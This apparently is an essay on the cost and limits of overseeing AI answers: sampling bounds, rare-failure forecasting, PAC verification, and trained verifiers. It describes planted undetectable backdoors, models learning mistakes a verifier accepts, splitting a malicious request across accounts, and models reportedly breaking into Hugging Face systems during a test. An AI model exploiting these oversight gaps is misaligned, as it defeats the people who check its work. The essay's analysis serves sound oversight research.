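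Even the best of these judges would accept many flawed proofs. Suppose one proof in ten is correct, and a judge with a balanced accuracy of 87.7 percent errs on 12.3 percent of both correct and flawed proofs. Of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 88 correct ones and 111 flawed ones. The search for better instructions also relied on proofs that experts had already graded, so experts had to do some checking before the small model could replace them.

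### Recognising such a task

For a new kind of question, c is likely to be close to D, the cost of regaining the skill in that domain, if all of these conditions hold:

- The answer comes without a certificate, or any argument that the overseer can follow.
- No affordable experiment would give a different result if the answer were wrong.
- Only a few answers are possible, or the overseer wants a verdict on each part of a long one.
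- The overseer can't score individual pieces of evidence without already having the skill.
- Nobody can solve the case by search or with a tool that already exists.

Paintings raise both kinds of question. Suppose a model says that a portrait dated 1650 is a modern fake. A chemist can look for titanium white, a pigment that nobody sold before the twentieth century. If the original paint layers contain it, the portrait is a fake, and the overseer needs to know nothing about art. Not finding it would be much weaker evidence that the portrait is genuine, since a careful forger would avoid the pigment.

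Suppose the model says that Rembrandt painted the portrait, and a second model says that one of his pupils did. Rembrandt and his pupil would have used the same pigments and canvas, so the remaining evidence may be in the brushwork. An overseer can learn to recognize Rembrandt's brushwork only from other paintings, and pupils may have painted some of those too. The dispute over "qapla" is similar but more extreme, because here documents establish who painted some of the works. If a receipt for the portrait turned up, the overseer could settle the question without studying any brushwork.

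An overseer who has to learn the skill can reuse it for every later question in the same domain. In the Klingon example, the first check takes about 1,000 hours and each one after that takes five minutes, so the average after 12,000 checks is ten minutes per check. But if the next question is about a painting, the overseer has to learn a new skill.

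## Checking every answer, a sample of answers, or the model itself

Nobody would spend 1,000 hours learning Klingon to check one sentence, but it could be worthwhile for 12,000 sentences. The number of answers matters just as much when an overseer compares checking a model's answers with relearning its whole skill. Checking N answers costs Nc in total, which equals the rederivation cost R when

N = R/c.

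### When the checks cost as much as the training

Suppose, for illustration, that training a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times Ostrovsky's rough figure for a frontier model. Suppose also that writing an answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, twenty times his figure for a response, to allow for some reasoning before the reply. If a second model uses the same amount of computation to check each answer, the checks will have used as much computation as training after 2.5 × 10¹¹ answers. If 1.2 billion people each get ten answers a week, this takes about 21 weeks.

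The result depends heavily on the inputs. The second row of the table uses Ostrovsky's figures, the third assumes five billion answers a day, and the last assumes that checking an answer takes a hundredth of the work of writing it.

| Training (operations) | One check (operations) | Answers per week | Break-even (answers) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 12 billion | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 21 weeks |
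| 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | 12 billion | 10¹² | 83 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 35 billion | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 7 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹³ | 12 billion | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 40 years |

These volumes are plausible, since *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day.

An overseer who retrains the model still has to run it on every case to compare answers, which takes an amount of computation a per case, so retraining isn't necessarily the better choice past the break-even point. The total computation is Nc for checking and R + Na for retraining. Retraining therefore takes less only if c is greater than a, and only after R/(c − a) answers. In the first row of the table, c equals a, so retraining always takes more computation, however many answers the model gives. If the check took three times as much computation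 as the answer, retraining would take less in total after about ten weeks.

Human checkers are far more expensive. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 12 billion answers a week, the checks would take 2 billion hours a week. That is the work of about 52 million full-time employees, each working 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed wage of 30 dollars an hour, each check would cost 5 dollars. Checking 98 million answers, which is less than an hour and a half of use, would cost 490 million dollars, as much as Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4.

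Checking every answer would take 52 million reviewers. No overseer will hire that many, and many answers don't need a reviewer. For example, someone who asks for a joke can tell whether it is funny. About 5,200 reviewers could check one answer in 10,000, but the overseer would have to choose which answers to check.

### What a clean random sample shows

By checking a random sample of answers, an overseer can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate across all answers, including the unchecked ones. If a fraction p of all answers is bad, about 3/p random checks will find at least one bad answer with 95 percent probability, by the same formula as for repeated attempts at a problem. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the overseer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the overseer needs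 about 3 million checks that find nothing wrong. At ten minutes per check, 3,000 checks take 500 hours, and 3 million take 250 people working for a year.

The number of failures a sample can miss depends on N, even though the size of the sample doesn't. In the example above, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 12 million bad answers a week, and a rate of one in a million would mean 12,000. To be 95 percent confident that the model produces fewer than one bad answer a week on average, the overseer would need 36 billion clean checks, which is three weeks of the model's output.

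The calculation also assumes that reviewers always recognise a bad answer. If they miss half, 3,000 clean checks support a bound of only 0.2 percent. If they can't recognise a kind of fault at all, the overseer can't use the sample to estimate how common it is.

Some failures are unacceptable even once. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. An overseer would like to study such behaviour before a model's release, but if it occurs with probability p on each attempt, plain sampling takes 1/p attempts on average to find one example.

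Xun and colleagues tested ways to get realistic examples with less work. They drew 50 million short responses from a small language model for each of 20 prompts, and used text patterns to identify behaviours such as profanity. They tried a range of methods on 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about one in ten to one in 100,000. Giving the model special instructions produced examples with little work, but they were a poor match for those it produces without them. Training the model on real examples eventually gave a better match, at around a million runs of the model, but this required finding those examples by sampling first. No method produced realistic examples with little work, even though a text pattern is much easier to test for than a subtle legal error.

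Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures instead of finding them. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every answer so far was harmless. They found that the highest probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows. If that probability is 10⁻ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks k by roughly the same factor.

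For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions produces harm one time in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 does so one time in a million. Then k has fallen from 9 to 6, two-thirds of its earlier value. If the pattern holds, k would be 4 for 10,000 questions and about 2.7 for 100,000, so the worst of the 100,000 would produce harm about one time in 460.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000 questions, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts rely on the ten most dangerous questions in the test set, so they are sensitive to chance. They also assume that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution.

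That assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a model gets one in ten questions about children's drug doses wrong, and one test question in 10,000 is about those doses. A sample of 3,000 answers has a 3 percent chance of including one of these errors. If a children's hospital then adopts the model and a tenth of its questions are about doses, one answer in a hundred will give wrong information about a dose.

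Deliberate failures can be even rarer. A thief who wants a model to approve one fraudulent payment needs it to fail only once, on an input the thief chooses. Even if the overseer samples from real use, so that the model can't recognise a test, the sample will almost certainly miss one bad payment among billions.

### Making the penalty fit the chance of detection

An overseer who checks only a sample of answers can still use the penalties Saunders proposes, which grow as the chance of detection shrinks. He quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued for the same principle in 1789. If the overseer checks 3,000 of 12 billion answers a week, any particular bad answer has a one in four million chance of being checked, so the penalty must be more than four million times what the system gains from that answer.

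Such a penalty works only against faults the system can detect, and Saunders describes two ways it can distort the system's behaviour. One is excessive caution. A system that has to write an original analysis can't read every book in the library, so it may repeat somebody's argument by accident. This is more likely when it writes about Shakespeare than about an obscure blog post, so it will choose to analyse the blog post even if people would value an analysis of Shakespeare more.

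The penalty can also encourage faults that are harder to detect. If it is fixed at 2,000 times the gain, the average penalty for a fault that the overseer catches one time in 1,000 is twice the gain. For a fault caught one time in a million, the average penalty is only a five-hundredth of the gain, so the system still benefits. To deter both, the overseer has to know how small the chance of detection can get. Saunders suggests using a lower bound on that chance, which would keep the deterrent and avoid some of the excess caution, but this bound is hardest to find for faults the overseer has never thought of.

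A company that supplies answers also can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns. If a bad answer earns it 1,000 dollars and the chance of detection is one in four million, the fine would have to be over 4 billion dollars to deter it.

### Verifying that a model is close to the best

An overseer can judge the whole model rather than individual answers, by checking whether it is about as good as it could be and requiring whoever trained it to help with the proof. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) calls this PAC verification, after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning.

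They consider rules that sort cases into two groups, such as ill and healthy. Let L(h) be the share of cases in a population that a rule h gets wrong, and let L(H) be the lowest share that any rule in a class H can achieve. A supplier proposes a rule and exchanges messages with a verifier, which can draw its own random cases with correct labels. The user picks an error margin ε and a failure probability δ, and the procedure has to meet two conditions:

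- If the supplier is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier accepts a rule with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Whatever the supplier does, the verifier accepts a rule worse than this with probability at most δ.

Checking a proposed rule is easy if the verifier knows that H contains a nearly perfect rule. The verifier can test the proposed rule on about 1/ε² random cases and accept it if it makes few mistakes. This number doesn't depend on the VC dimension d of H, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules in H can produce every possible pattern of labels. Learning a rule takes more cases as d grows, so the saving from checking a rule instead of learning one can be arbitrarily large.

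Usually nobody knows how often the best rule in H errs. A rule that errs on 15 percent of cases may be close to the best or far from it, so the supplier has to prove that no other rule in H does much better.

For example, each rule in H might call a patient ill if a certain blood marker is above a cut-off, and the supplier might propose a cut-off that errs on 15 percent of patients. To prove that no cut-off does better, the supplier points out that 15 percent of patients are ill with a marker below 40, and another 15 percent are healthy with a marker above 60. A cut-off low enough to catch any of those ill patients will call all of those healthy patients ill. Every cut-off therefore gets at least one of the two groups entirely wrong, so it errs on at least 15 percent of patients. The verifier can confirm the size of both groups with a small random sample, without searching for the best cut-off.

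Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made of d cut-offs side by side. The supplier has to describe d pairs of groups, but the verifier can check them all together with roughly √d cases, while learning the rule takes about d. The verifier needs fewer cases because it only tests whether cases fall into the groups in the claimed proportions. If the claim is badly wrong, some groups will turn up repeatedly long before the verifier has seen a case from every group.

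A larger saving is impossible in general. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least about √d/ε² random labelled cases, compared with d/ε² for learning. If d is one million and ε is 0.1, and we ignore constant factors, the verifier needs at least about 100,000 cases, compared with 100 million for learning. Not every class allows this saving, and Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one for which verifying takes nearly as many cases as learning.

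The same limit affects a verifier that asks for averages, such as the share of patients over 60, instead of drawing cases. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proves this by showing that about log(k)/τ² random cases are enough to answer k such questions to within τ, provided the questions are public. If k were too small, the verifier could answer its questions from those cases and so verify with fewer cases than Mutreja and Shafer's minimum. The number of questions must therefore grow exponentially with √d.

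The minimum comes from cases whose labels are partly random. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that a fixed function determines every label. If the supplier also has unlimited computing power, the verifier needs only a constant number of labelled cases for any class, however large its VC dimension. The paper calls this case trivial and focuses mainly on suppliers with realistic computing power.

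One of their results for such suppliers concerns functions that depend on only k of a case's n features. The supplier can look up the label of any case it chooses, while the verifier sees only labeled cases drawn uniformly at random from all possible cases. The verifier needs about 2ᵏ of these, regardless of n. With ten relevant features, that is about a thousand times some constant, whether each case has 100 features or a million.

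### Confirming a claimed score

A regulator may only want to confirm the accuracy that a developer claims for its model, and may not care whether the model is the best in its class. Couteau and colleagues show how the developer can do most of the verification work without the regulator having to trust the developer.

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 95 percent of questions correctly. The regulator draws 40,000 new questions, and the developer runs the model on them and reports a score for each answer. If only 94 percent of the answers are correct, the developer has to falsify at least 1 percent of the scores to support its claim. The regulator can then rescore 300 answers picked at random and have a 95 percent chance of finding a false score. At ten minutes per answer, this takes 50 hours, compared with more than 6,600 hours to score all the answers.

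To detect a gap of g between the claimed and true scores, the developer scores about 1/g² answers and the regulator about 1/g. The regulator still has to collect about 1/g² questions, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange of messages can avoid this when the questions come from the real world. If a program generates the questions, the regulator needs only about 1/g of them, but the result then measures the model's accuracy on artificial questions.

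People also disagree about scores. The method still works if g is more than twice the average disagreement between the developer's scores and the regulator's. For example, if they honestly disagree on 2 percent of answers, the regulator can't use the method to detect an exaggeration of less than 4 percentage points.

### Inputs that somebody chose

All of these guarantees are averages over a population, so a model can meet them and still fail on an input that somebody has chosen. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a very strong form of this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

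"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans, then tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company can still hide a backdoor in the model. Anyone with a secret key can then make a tiny change to an application and get the decision they want. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the model differs from an honest version. For some simple kinds of model, an expert who has the weights and the training data still can't tell the two apart.

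The bank could demand proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, since a dishonest company can hide a backdoor by choosing them. The bank would also need to know which procedure to ask for, and it may have hired the company because it lacked that knowledge.

A loan officer judging a single application can still see that the applicant has no income, whether or not the application contains a signal that triggers a backdoor in the model. A sound check of a single answer therefore protects against backdoors that no test of the model can find. But the bank bought the model to avoid paying an officer to read every application.

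Researchers have since looked for ways to protect a single input with less work. One idea comes from work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find x + y, the overseer picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three steps fails about 15 percent of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. A majority vote over many runs will almost certainly be right, even if the program always gets x + y wrong when given it directly.

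Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give a method for correcting a model's output on a single input when the correct outputs lie close to a linear function of n features. The method picks two random points on a line through that input and runs the model on them. Each point looks like an ordinary random input, so the model is probably accurate there. The method extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to estimate the output at the original input, repeats this with other points, and takes the median of the estimates.

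This needs no new labelled data, and the number of runs doesn't grow with n. Relearning the function would take at least about n labelled examples. But small errors grow as the line is extended. In the basic version, the model's error on ordinary inputs has to be about 20n times smaller than the error the overseer will accept in the corrected output. The correct outputs also have to follow a pattern simple enough to extend, and whether a borrower will repay a loan probably doesn't follow one.

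*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an overseer who can inspect the model and only has to flag a suspicious input. The attacker must insert a backdoor for a randomly chosen input, and can change the model's behaviour on at most a share ε of all inputs. An overseer with unlimited computing power almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. But this overseer relearns the function several times from small samples and takes a vote, so the check involves much of the work of learning.

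With realistic limits on computation, the result depends on the kind of model. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. If the inputs are uniformly random, an overseer can check one input to a tree about as quickly as the tree can classify it, which is faster than learning the tree. For general computer circuits, which can represent far more complicated functions, no efficient defence of this kind exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

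### Verifiers that also need checking

An overseer with billions of answers will probably train another model to check them, so that each check takes little computation. Suppose training this verifier takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the training in the first example. If it checks 2.5 × 10¹¹ answers, its training adds only 1 percent to the computation needed to produce each answer.

But the verifier is now an amortized skill that the overseer has to trust. A fixed procedure, such as the one that checks a self-proving model's answers, doesn't have this problem. The overseer needs evidence that a trained verifier is reliable, and gathering it can take more resources than the training.

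For the overseer to be 95 percent confident that the verifier accepts fewer than one bad answer in 1,000, the verifier has to reject every one of about 3,000 answers that experts know to be bad. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the experts have to read about 3 million answers to find those 3,000, which at ten minutes each is again 250 years of work. They could write bad answers themselves or prompt a model to produce them, but those may differ from the mistakes that occur in real use, as they did in Xun and colleagues' experiments.

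Evidence that a verifier is reliable also goes out of date. If developers use the verifier's judgements to train the model it checks, the model may learn to make mistakes that the verifier accepts. Even without further training, a model can keep trying answers until one passes. If the verifier accepts 1 in 1,000 wrong answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 63 percent chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 different wrong answers. The overseer therefore has to test the verifier again whenever the model changes, and limit how many answers the model can try.

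A verifier trained by an outside company may also contain a backdoor. A second verifier could check the first, but the overseer would then need a reason to trust the second. At some point the overseer has to rely on something other than a trained verifier, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a person who can judge the case.

### Harm spread over many answers

Even a perfect check of every answer can miss a harm that shows up only across many answers. Suppose a bank's model approves 80 percent of applicants from one district and 76 percent from another whose applicants have the same finances. The bank may be able to defend each refusal, since many applications are borderline. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the approval rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring each rate to within two percentage points with 99 percent confidence takes about 6,600 applications from each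 district.

Couteau and colleagues show that their method can test for this kind of unfairness, with the developer again doing most of the scoring. The method can also test calibration, which is a property of a set of forecasts and not of any single one. In a well-calibrated set, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

The overseer may not know which groups to compare. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives the example of patients with a certain disease, each described by n yes-or-no features. If every combination of features is equally common in the general population, a researcher can test whether the same is true of the patients. Testing for every possible difference takes about 2^(n/2) patients, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features.

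Looking only for groups that a simple rule, such as a small decision tree, can describe takes far fewer patients. If the rules have VC dimension d, about d/ε² patients are enough to detect any such group whose share of the patients differs from its share of the population by more than ε. For d = 500 and ε = 0.05, this is about 200,000 patients, ignoring constant factors. Bun and colleagues also use tests of this kind to build new PAC verification procedures. An overseer could apply the same idea to the people a model refuses or misadvises, but would still miss any group that none of the simple rules describes.

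Some harms come from combining answers. Someone could ask a model for a malicious program in two harmless-looking parts, then put them together. With 12 billion answers a week, an overseer who compared every pair to catch this would have to examine about 7 × 10¹⁹ pairs, six billion times the number of answers. Comparing only the ten answers each person receives reduces this to 54 billion pairs, but would miss someone who asks for the two parts from different accounts.
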